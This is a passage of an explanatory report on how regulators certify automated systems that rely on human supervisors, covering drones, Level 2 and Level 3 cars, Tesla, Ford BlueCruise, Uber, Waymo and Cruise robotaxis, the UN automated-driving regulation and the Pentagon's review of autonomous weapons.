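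Tests for remote supervisors vary but, like those for airline pilots, they mostly measure whether someone is qualified, not how often that person misses a problem. In the United States, people who fly small drones commercially must pass a 60-question multiple-choice exam but no flying test. In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules for highly automated drones flying beyond the operator's sight. The people overseeing these drones would not need individual pilot certificates, and their training would be left largely to the company. International standards for remote pilots of larger aircraft do require them to demonstrate their skill.

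Even a supervisor who knows how to divert an aircraft may miss a fault while watching several aircraft at once. A remote supervisor also cannot feel an odd vibration or smell smoke, so they depend more on the aircraft's alerts than an onboard pilot does.

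## Why do most cars that steer themselves leave the driver responsible?

BMW has sold two systems that steer its cars on German motorways. The Level 3 system cost €6,000 and let the driver watch a film, but only at up to 60 km/h. The Level 2 system costs €1,450 on the iX3 and works at up to 130 km/h, but the driver has to keep watching the road. heise's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW is dropping the Level 3 system from the 7 Series, the only model that offered it.

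BMW could offer self-steering at more than twice the speed and about a quarter of the price when the driver stayed responsible. This is partly because the law sets different duties for systems that leave the driver responsible and systems that don't.

### What the law requires at each level

The European Union, Japan and many other countries apply vehicle regulations written at the United Nations. These regulations require both kinds of system to be approved before sale, but the maker has to prove different things for each.

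Regulation 157 covers "automated lane keeping", which is Level 3. While the system is on, the car must handle every situation, including its own faults, and must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For one common danger, a vehicle cutting in, the guidance compares the car with a model of a skilled driver who starts braking 0.75 seconds after perceiving the risk. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car normally has to keep driving for at least ten seconds and then stop. It must also record when the system was on.

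Regulation 171 covers Level 2, under the name "driver control assistance systems". The car must monitor the driver and give warnings, and the driver must be able to override it. But the car doesn't have to cope with everything it may meet on the roads where it operates. *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* (Mütze, 2024) explains that regulators accept this lower performance because a driver is there to intervene. Mütze, who works for the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group in Brussels, objects that the regulation lets a driver look away for up to five seconds, 2.5 times as long as is considered safe. A car at 130 km/h travels 180 metres in five seconds.

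These two regulations are the clearest support so far for the claim that naming a supervisor lowers the burden of proof. A Level 2 car is allowed to fail in situations that a Level 3 car must handle, and Regulation 171 does not limit how often drivers may miss those failures.

The United States is different because federal law requires no approval before sale at either level, and no federal standard covers automated steering. The extra burden of Level 3 comes from other sources:

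- State permits: California requires a permit to test or sell a car at Level 3 or above. To sell one, the maker must submit test results, describe the conditions the car can handle and fit a recorder that saves the 30 seconds before a crash. Level 2 cars need no such permit.
- Reporting: makers must tell NHTSA about serious crashes at Level 2, such as those that kill someone or set off an airbag. From Level 3 upwards, they must report many minor crashes too.
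- Liability: a maker that tells drivers they may look away is more likely to have to answer for what happens next.

China controls Level 3 most tightly. In December 2025, its industry ministry issued its first Level 3 permits, to two models. One, from Changan, may drive itself in traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and the other, from Arcfox, may do so in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. Both are restricted to specified roads and company fleets, whereas Level 2 systems are common in cars anyone can buy. After three people died in a Xiaomi car in March 2025, the ministry told carmakers to stop advertising Level 2 systems as autonomous, and in September it published a draft safety standard for these systems.

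### The Level 2 loophole

Koopman developed his argument about the Level 2 loophole with William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami. They warn that a company developing a driverless car can avoid many state laws by giving customers unfinished software, calling it Level 2 and telling them to supervise it. This exposes other road users to a test programme without the permits, trained drivers and reports that the state requires of openly declared tests.

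*Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021), a post on Koopman's blog, proposes dividing cars by function. Systems that resemble cruise control would stay under ordinary rules. Anything more advanced would count as a test platform, and its maker would have to follow SAE J3018, a standard for testing on public roads. Koopman also warns that a company could classify a car with no driver controls as Level 2 because an employee watches it remotely, perhaps while also watching nine other cars.

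Tesla's letters to California's Department of Motor Vehicles are the best-known test of this argument. In late 2020, Tesla gave some customers an early version of software that could drive on city streets, and the department asked about its status. Tesla's lawyer replied that the feature was Level 2 and would still be Level 2 in its final release. The letter listed things the software might not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and bad weather. Tesla added that it would not release truly autonomous features to the public until it had validated them and obtained any necessary permits.

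According to the department's notes of a call in March 2021, Tesla's head of Autopilot software said that chief executive Elon Musk's prediction of full autonomy within the year did not match engineering reality. The notes also record that drivers would have to intervene no more than about once in one or two million miles before the system could move to a higher level.

These documents support the makers' usual reply that the Level 2 label is accurate. A car that may not respond to a fire engine needs a supervisor, and calling it Level 4 would mislead people. *J3016* also defines Level 2 as a system with only a limited ability to detect and respond to events, which fits these cars. On this view, they are exempt because the legislature chose to regulate only cars that drive themselves, not because of a loophole.

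Koopman and Widen's answer depends on what Tesla intended, which people outside the company can't easily tell. Under *J3016*, a prototype takes the level of the product it is meant to become. Tesla sold the software as "Full Self-Driving" and promised owners that their cars would eventually drive without a driver. If the city-driving feature was an early version of that driverless system, it was a Level 4 prototype, but if it was a separate product that would always need a driver, Tesla's letter was accurate.

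Tesla's motive is unclear from the letters, since a company avoiding permits and a company with an immature product could have sent the same ones. But they do show how useful the label was. Tesla held a California permit for testing with a driver but reported no test miles under it for 2020 to 2024. During those years, hundreds of thousands of customers got the software. Tesla's February 2023 recall of the software, over its behaviour at junctions and around speed limits, covered about 363,000 cars.

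In January 2022, California's regulator told Tesla that it was reconsidering its classification of the company's cars because of software updates, videos of dangerous driving and federal investigations. But it found it easier to prove that a name misled customers than to prove what level a car was, and its main action concerned advertising. That July, it accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", and in December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding against the company. Tesla avoided a suspension of its licence to sell cars by changing its marketing.

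### The rise and retreat of Level 3

Few carmakers have taken on the duties of Level 3, and most of those have since withdrawn.

| System | On sale from | Where it could drive itself | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | 2021 | Japanese expressways, up to 50 km/h | Honda leased out 100 cars |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot | 2022 | German motorways, up to 60 km/h and later 95; some highways in California and Nevada, up to 64 km/h | Dropped from the new S-Class in 2026 |
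| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | 2024 | German motorways, up to 60 km/h | Dropped from the 7 Series in 2026 |
| Stellantis AutoDrive | Never | Designed for up to 60 km/h | Shelved in 2025 |

Drive Pilot was the only system in America that let the owner of a private car look away from the road, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* adds that it worked only in clear daylight and cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware.

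BMW and Mercedes mostly blame weak demand. BMW's head of development said in March 2026 that Level 3 could not yet make a profit (S&P Global, 2026). In November, BMW was still developing the technology but not selling it in the new 7 Series (Padeanu, 2026, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*). Mercedes now plans to go straight from Level 2 to Level 4. Its technology chief expects Level 4 in production cars only after 2030, according to the Chinese news report *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (凤凰网, 2026). Stellantis cited the complexity of validation, a reason closer to the certification gap, along with high cost and limited interest (S&P Global, 2026).

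Legal speed limits for the technology do not explain the retreat. Regulation 157 has allowed Level 3 systems at up to 130 km/h since January 2023, but no maker in Germany went above 95 km/h. Permit rules do not fully explain it in America either. Mercedes offered Drive Pilot in California, which has a demanding permit process, but not in Texas, which requires no authorisation at Level 3.

Demand was weak partly because validation was difficult. Mercedes and BMW had to vouch for everything the car did while the driver looked away, so they limited their systems to slow motorway traffic, and drivers had little use for a system that worked only there. Extending it to faster roads or rain would have made it more attractive, but would also have required more sensors and evidence. With a Level 2 system, a maker can cover those conditions now and leave the remaining failures to the driver. Mercedes's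 replacement for Drive Pilot steers on city streets as well as motorways.

Level 2 approval also lets makers sell their systems in many countries. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that BMW can offer its assistance system in 60 countries because the system is approved under UN rules. Some makers still plan to let drivers look away. Ford plans to offer its first system that allows this in 2028, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026).

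### Tesla's supervised system in Europe

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has examined a supervised system much more thoroughly than any American authority was required to. It tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for more than a year and a half on a track and on public roads before approving it in April 2026. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to grab it at once, and the car monitors their eyes. If they keep looking away, the system eventually locks them out temporarily.

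The software did more than existing rules allowed, so Tesla used a European procedure for new technology. The applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as current requirements ensure, according to Traficom, the Finnish transport agency. The approval applied only in the Netherlands at first, but other countries could recognise it, and Lithuania and Estonia soon did (ETSC, *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking*). By late November, Tesla had the support of 12 of the 27 EU members, three short of the number needed for EU-wide approval (Prior, *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*, 2026). Those in favour must also represent 65% of the EU's population. A vote could take place on December 15 (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026). In China, the supervised system is available only on a limited basis (EconoTimes, *Musk Expects Tesla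 FSD Approvals in the EU and China in December*, 2026).

Having a driver supervise the car therefore does not exempt a European carmaker from scrutiny. Tesla evidently found the process burdensome. Emails obtained by Reuters show that Tesla pressed the Dutch authority to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*).

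Some regulatory scrutiny has changed Tesla's self-driving software. Sweden's transport administration urged the EU to reject the software unless Tesla removed its ability to break speed limits (Vimal, 2026, *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*). In November, the Dutch authority approved a change that cut how far the car can exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a street with a 50 km/h limit, the car's maximum speed falls from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. The European Commission wants further safety changes before an EU-wide approval (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

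The dispute over human supervision is harder to settle. RDW states that the system improves road safety when drivers use it correctly, and that strict monitoring makes it safer than other assistance systems. But correct use requires the supervision that critics doubt drivers will provide. In a letter to ministers, ETSC replied that there was no public evidence for the safety benefit. RDW's explanation of the approval describes how the car reacts to inattentive drivers, but gives no figure for how often attentive drivers miss the car's mistakes.

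### What federal investigators found about Autopilot

Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler Level 2 system, has the longest record of supervision by ordinary drivers. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021, after Teslas using it repeatedly hit emergency vehicles parked at the roadside.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes before closing its Autopilot investigation in April 2024. It set aside about half, for example because another driver was at fault or there was too little data. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. In 59 of the 109 crashes where investigators could judge visibility, the hazard had been in view for five seconds or more. They linked foreseeable misuse of Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes and concluded that its checks on drivers were too weak for such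 a permissive system.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. The remedy was a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks on attention and suspended drivers who repeatedly ignored them. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy four months later, after 20 crashes in updated cars. One of its concerns was that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it.

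It then investigated Full Self-Driving. An inquiry from October 2024 concerns crashes in glare, fog and dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Another, from October 2025, began with 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws, for example by running red lights. ETSC noted in June 2026 that both were still open.

Mütze describes one study which found that Autopilot users did not trust the system to a dangerous degree. The study attributed this to Autopilot making mistakes often enough to keep them alert, so the finding would not apply to software that rarely fails.

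### Two crashes with Ford BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways and uses a camera to check that they are watching the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in which this check failed.

On February 24, 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise was travelling at about 75 mph in San Antonio when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, so the Ford driver had about 12 seconds to see the Honda, but he was mostly looking at the navigation screen. The car warned him 29 seconds and eight seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, he looked at the road for no more than 0.4 seconds in total, but the monitoring software classified him as attentive. It gave a warning only after a driver had looked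 away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count.

Eight days later, a Ford in Philadelphia hit two stopped cars and killed both their drivers. It was doing 72 mph where roadworks had reduced the limit to 45. The driver had been drinking and was probably using her phone. Ford's camera could not tell a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it.

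Neither Ford braked. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down, at speeds above 65 mph, for a vehicle its sensors had never registered as moving, because a sign or bridge could otherwise cause sudden braking. A separate emergency braking system might still have reacted, but Ford told investigators it did not expect current sensors to identify a stationary car with enough confidence at night and at that speed. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph threshold.

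So Ford was relying on drivers to catch a type of failure it had not clearly described to them. Koopman argues that a supervised car should have limits that a layperson can easily recognise. In his view, a car that stops at most red lights is arguably more dangerous than one that stops at none, because drivers of the second car know they have to stop it themselves. A car that brakes for stopped traffic at 60 mph but not at 70 leaves drivers similarly confused about when they need to brake.

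The NTSB blamed both drivers for failing to respond, which it attributed partly to overreliance on the automation. It also faulted Ford for letting drivers set the speed up to 20 mph above the limit and switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise. The board asked NHTSA to require effective driver monitoring, for which the United States has no federal standard.

### Ratings for driver monitoring

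The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has tried to fill that gap. In *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020), it recommended that cars monitor drivers in several ways, escalate their warnings quickly, and slow to a stop if the driver doesn't respond. It also recommended locking that driver out of the system for the rest of the trip. No carmaker did all of this at the time.

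The institute published its first ratings of these safeguards in March 2024. It rated 11 of 14 systems poor, including BlueCruise, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Two were marginal, one, from Lexus, was acceptable, and none was good.

The ratings measure how a car responds to an inattentive driver, not how many crashes better safeguards would prevent. They also do not cover drivers who watch the road but trust the car too much, as in the Volvo experiments. But they show that most makers had not taken precautions that were already technically possible. A maker would have more reason to take them if its approval depended on human supervision.

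### When the supervisor is a professional

Trained, paid supervisors don't always prevent fatal crashes. Uber employed them in its test cars, and on March 18, 2018, one of those cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her, for example from a vehicle to a bicycle, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay at that point to prevent needless hard braking, and had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

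Uber's design relied on the operator to handle emergencies but gave her no useful warning of one. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

The National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and failing to address their complacency effectively. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers seldom checked the recordings. A second person or regular checks might well have caught the phone use, so the case is evidence against relying on unmonitored professionals rather than on professionals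 in general. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

### What crash counts leave out

Federal crash reports cannot show which Level 2 systems are the most dangerous. The NTSB counted 2,439 reports from Tesla between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total. Ford submitted 35, and nine makers submitted fewer than ten each.

Tesla's total is about 70 times Ford's, but a maker that collects less data can look safer than it is. Even if Tesla's customers drove 70 times as many miles with the system on, the two crash rates might not be equal, because the companies don't learn of all their crashes. Most of Tesla's reports came from data that its cars transmit automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when investigators contacted it.

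Tesla does publish mileage. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot, compared with a national average of about one per 700,000. But people use Autopilot largely on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile, and the national figure includes much older cars. According to ETSC, Reuters reported in June 2026 that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data about Full Self-Driving.

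The IIHS made a fairer comparison, between similar Nissan and BMW models, and found that those with Level 2 systems crashed no less often than those with only collision warnings, automatic braking and similar aids. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better. The result does not support the idea that supervised steering makes driving safer, but it does not show that it makes driving more dangerous either.

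Even with an accurate crash rate, investigators could not calculate the miss rate without also knowing how many dangerous failures drivers corrected, and those failures don't appear in crash reports. California requires companies with a permit to test self-driving cars to report each time the driver takes over for safety reasons. These reports are an imperfect measure because companies judge for themselves which takeovers count, but a company that classifies its system as Level 2 does not have to file them.

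## How did driverless taxis reach the road without a driver to fall back on?

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its driverless service to the public in suburban Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. It had driven far fewer than the 275 million death-free miles that RAND's calculation requires. More than two years later, Waymo (2023) reported on its first million miles without a driver. By the rule of three, even a million miles without a death could not rule out a death rate 275 times the human average.

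Waymo is the strongest counterexample to the hypothesis that companies always keep a supervisor when they cannot prove a machine safe, because it removed its drivers without such proof. It therefore matters whom Waymo had to convince and what evidence it used.

### Permits in California and elsewhere

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and offering the cars to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. To test without a driver, a company must certify that the car works at Level 4 or 5, keep a communication link to a remote operator, and give emergency services a plan for dealing with the car. Neither agency sets a maximum failure rate for the car.

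Other states asked for less. A 2018 order by Arizona's governor required little more than a written statement that the car could obey traffic law and bring itself to a safe stop. Texas required no authorisation until 2026.

Waymo removed its drivers first in Arizona, which suggests that the rules had some influence, although Phoenix also has wide streets and little rain. California's permit requirements did not keep driverless cars out for long, and by June 2026 the state accounted for about 55% of Waymo's driverless miles.

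No American authority, including those that could refuse permission, required Waymo to show statistically that its cars were as safe as human drivers. The certification gap was as wide as RAND had calculated, but without that requirement it could not hold Waymo back, so the company had to decide for itself when the evidence was good enough.

### Waymo's safety case

Waymo bases that decision on a safety case, an argument that a given version of the system poses no unreasonable risk. Before releasing new software or hardware, the company checks whether it meets Waymo's own acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving and the operations that support it.

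The argument is easier to make because Waymo limits where its cars drive. This operational design domain began as part of suburban Phoenix and has grown city by city. Engineers map the streets in advance, so they have far fewer situations to consider than the makers of a car that customers can drive anywhere.

Within those limits, Waymo tests how its cars handle dangerous situations. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results show that the software avoids some deadly human mistakes, but they cannot show mistakes that only a machine would make, because the sample included no crashes caused by them.

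Waymo also compares its cars with a model of a driver who is sober and has their eyes on the danger. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or looking at a phone.

Waymo removed the human driver in stages. Its cars had carried trained safety drivers since 2009, when it was a Google project. When it enters a new city, it generally starts with specialists at the wheel, then carries employees in cars with no one in the front seats, and then opens the service to the public. Waymo therefore relied on supervisors while its evidence was weakest, as the hypothesis predicts, but treated them as temporary.

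### The record after 271 million miles

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
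| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |

The Waymo figures include crashes that other people caused. Because there were only three serious crashes, the true reduction in that category could plausibly be from about 85% to 99%. Injury crashes fell least for rear-end collisions, by 48%, compared with 96% at intersections.

The human benchmark comes from police reports in the counties where Waymo operates. Researchers gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. They also raised the number of human injury crashes to account for the 32% that go unreported. They did not adjust the counts for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes Waymo's advantage there look smaller than it is.

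Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used published, peer-reviewed methods and lets anyone download the data. A study of insurance claims with the insurer Swiss Re had similar results. Over 25 million miles, it found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than for recent human-driven models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

The results apply only to the conditions Waymo has driven in. They cover surface streets in cities with little or no snow, and exclude freeways because Waymo has driven too little on them for a comparison. They combine many versions of the software, so a bad update could take some time to show up in the average. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

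Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths because its cars have driven too few miles. At the national rate RAND used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so even zero deaths would only just count as evidence of improvement. Waymo's cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash, if crashes are counted regardless of blame. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others.

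There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets, but Waymo collected nearly all of it after removing the driver.

### Advice from a distance

A driverless taxi can still get help from a person. If a Waymo cannot determine whether a lane is closed, for example, it can send a question to a remote agent, who looks at the scene and suggests what to do. The car keeps driving itself and does not have to follow the suggestion. Under live supervision, by contrast, a person watches all the time and has to notice trouble without being prompted.

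Waymo has too few remote agents to supervise every car live. In February 2026, it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half of the agents worked in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a response team in the United States could move a stopped car.

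Remote advice, like a takeover request in a Level 3 car, does not help when the car does not detect a problem. It therefore earns almost no certification credit for sudden dangers, and hidden drivers stepping in at the last moment cannot explain Waymo's low injury rate.

How much the cars depend on advice is harder to establish. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes an inquiry into seven American companies, all of which refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars. But in 2023 the chief executive of Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, had said that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time.

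The companies that answered Markey's questions about delays reported one-way averages of 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for those overseas. A car at 30 mph travels about 11 feet in 250 milliseconds. These figures cover only the connection, and a person also needs time to understand the scene and reply.

A slow reply isn't necessarily dangerous if the car can wait safely. Interiano (2026) says in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answers, Aurora's driverless trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Stopping in a city can cause other problems. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos sent requests for confirmation at the same time, and the backlog left some of them blocking streets.

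Remote staff can also introduce errors. All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Yet the NTSB found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information.

Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that regulators should judge whether the car and its remote staff together are acceptably safe. Waymo's crash statistics partly measure this, since they include crashes whether or not an agent contributed, but they omit illegal manoeuvres that happen to hurt nobody. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and planned a bill that would set standards for connection delays, qualifications and reporting.

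### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars obstructed fire crews.

On October 2, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a standard safety maneuver for a driverless car, but here it injured her further. A human driver would probably have known that someone might be under the car.

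The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing the dragging at first. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter write in *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) that losing the permits severely weakened Cruise and strengthened Waymo's lead. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

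California used no measured limit on failures when it approved Cruise or when it withdrew the approval. A single crash could not show whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous overall than human drivers. But the permit let the state quickly take the cars off the road once it no longer trusted what the company said about them.

### Tesla's safety monitors

Tesla began its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. This safety monitor could tell the car to stop but had no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla later moved the monitor to the driver's seat for trips that used highways.

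Chief executive Elon Musk announced in January 2026 that Tesla was removing the monitors, but the change took much longer than the announcement implied. Figures from an independent tracking site first suggested in August that the whole Austin service was running without them, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026). Tesla's total of unsupervised miles rose from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by September 3, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). In February, Waymo was driving a million miles about every two days.

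Tesla is thus roughly where Waymo was in early 2023, with too few miles to draw useful conclusions about deaths. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company, Motorhead (2026) argues that the crash rate of Tesla's taxis has worsened and cites five interventions by remote operators as a reason to doubt that the cars are really Level 4. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, which goes beyond the advice that Waymo's agents give. This is compatible with Level 4 if the car has already stopped safely, but not if staff have to rescue it because it cannot stop safely by itself.

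Tesla's taxi service in California and Texas illustrates the effect of regulation. When the company began offering rides in the San Francisco Bay Area in July 2025, it had a permit to carry passengers in cars with human drivers but none for driverless service, so an employee sat in the driver's seat and supervised. The driver's seat was empty in Texas, where the company needed no permit at the time.

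Tesla was running similar cars in both states at the same time, and it gave the human a larger role in the state with the heavier requirements. This fits the claim that organisations choose a lower level of autonomy to avoid a burden of proof. But Bay Area streets may be harder to drive on, and Tesla may have wanted to perfect the service in one city first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the requirements. Waymo, which had more evidence, obtained the permits and ran driverless cars in both states.

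Tesla's Cybercab leaves less room for such a choice because it has no steering wheel. Owners of other Teslas can supervise software that is not ready to drive alone. A Cybercab owner cannot take over, so Tesla has to vouch for the software or leave the car parked. Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that the company planned to start selling the car to the public by the end of 2026, and objects that buyers would not be able to use it.

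### The UN regulation on automated driving

On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global requirements for cars that do all the driving. They come in two versions. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as those in the European Union. A parallel "global technical regulation" also suits countries like the United States, where makers certify their own cars.

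Both rely on a safety case, in which the maker must describe where the system can operate, identify the hazards, and argue from evidence that no unreasonable risk remains. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the maker must show that its simulations are credible. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that the maker must also run a safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life, with regular internal and external audits. Authorities may demand demonstrations or further tests. Once the cars are on the road, the maker must record safety data, monitor performance and report serious events.

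The rules set no numerical limit on crashes or failures. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting said the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. Regulators can therefore approve driverless cars without the mileage that RAND calculated, and monitoring should expose some mistakes missed during approval. But as with airliner software, auditors can confirm that a maker followed a sound process without knowing the failure rate.

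Regulation 185 had not taken effect by early December 2026. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months from July 30 to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. The European Union has had its own approval procedure for fully automated vehicles since 2022. In the United States, the global version changes nothing unless the government writes it into national law, and Sidley thinks it almost certainly won't adopt the text.

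GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* describes a proposal to revise the regulation, which refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination". The revision would add definitions that separate monitoring, assistance and intervention. Without them, a maker and an authority could disagree about how much human help a driverless car may have.

The required standard of driving is also hard to define. UN News reports that an automated car must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Regulation 157, the existing rule for Level 3, includes two computer models of such a driver. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both on 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in. One model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three cases.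 The other braked much earlier than the real drivers.

The sample excluded distracted drivers and anyone who failed to avoid the crash, so the drivers who remained probably did better than average. But the models should represent attentive drivers who avoid crashes. A regulator who used the slower model could excuse an automated car for crashes that such drivers prevent, while one who used the more cautious model could fault the car for crashes that few of them would have avoided.

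## Which autonomous weapons must pass the Pentagon's senior review?

In the US armed services, most weapons that pick their own targets need two rounds of senior approval. The services therefore have less freedom over these weapons than Waymo, which decided for itself when its cars no longer needed a driver. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected needs neither round of approval, even if its software finds and ranks the targets for the operator.

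The rules for senior review come from Directive 3000.09, whose latest public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). They give designers a reason to leave the choice of target to a person. It is hard to tell whether any designer has done so for that reason, because the Pentagon discloses almost nothing about which weapons it has reviewed.

### What the directive requires of people

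The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People often claim that American weapons always have a human in the loop, but CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the policy had never used the phrase "human in the loop", and the revised text doesn't use it either.

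According to the Congressional Research Service, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote an example from one of the Service's analysts, in which a person assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy a weapon that can then operate by itself. A 2018 government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the circumstances, so the phrase sets no fixed minimum for human judgment.

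Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

### Tests for every weapon

The directive covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not cyber weapons, mines, manually guided munitions or unarmed vehicles. The services must rigorously test every weapon it covers, including those exempt from senior review, regardless of the procurement route.

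Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that developers can quickly reprogram any AI. After the first operational tests, they must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. A change that gives the weapon a new operating state, such as a new way of searching, may require tests of that state or of the whole weapon. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more testing. On paper, these rules address the problem that software updates weaken earlier evidence.

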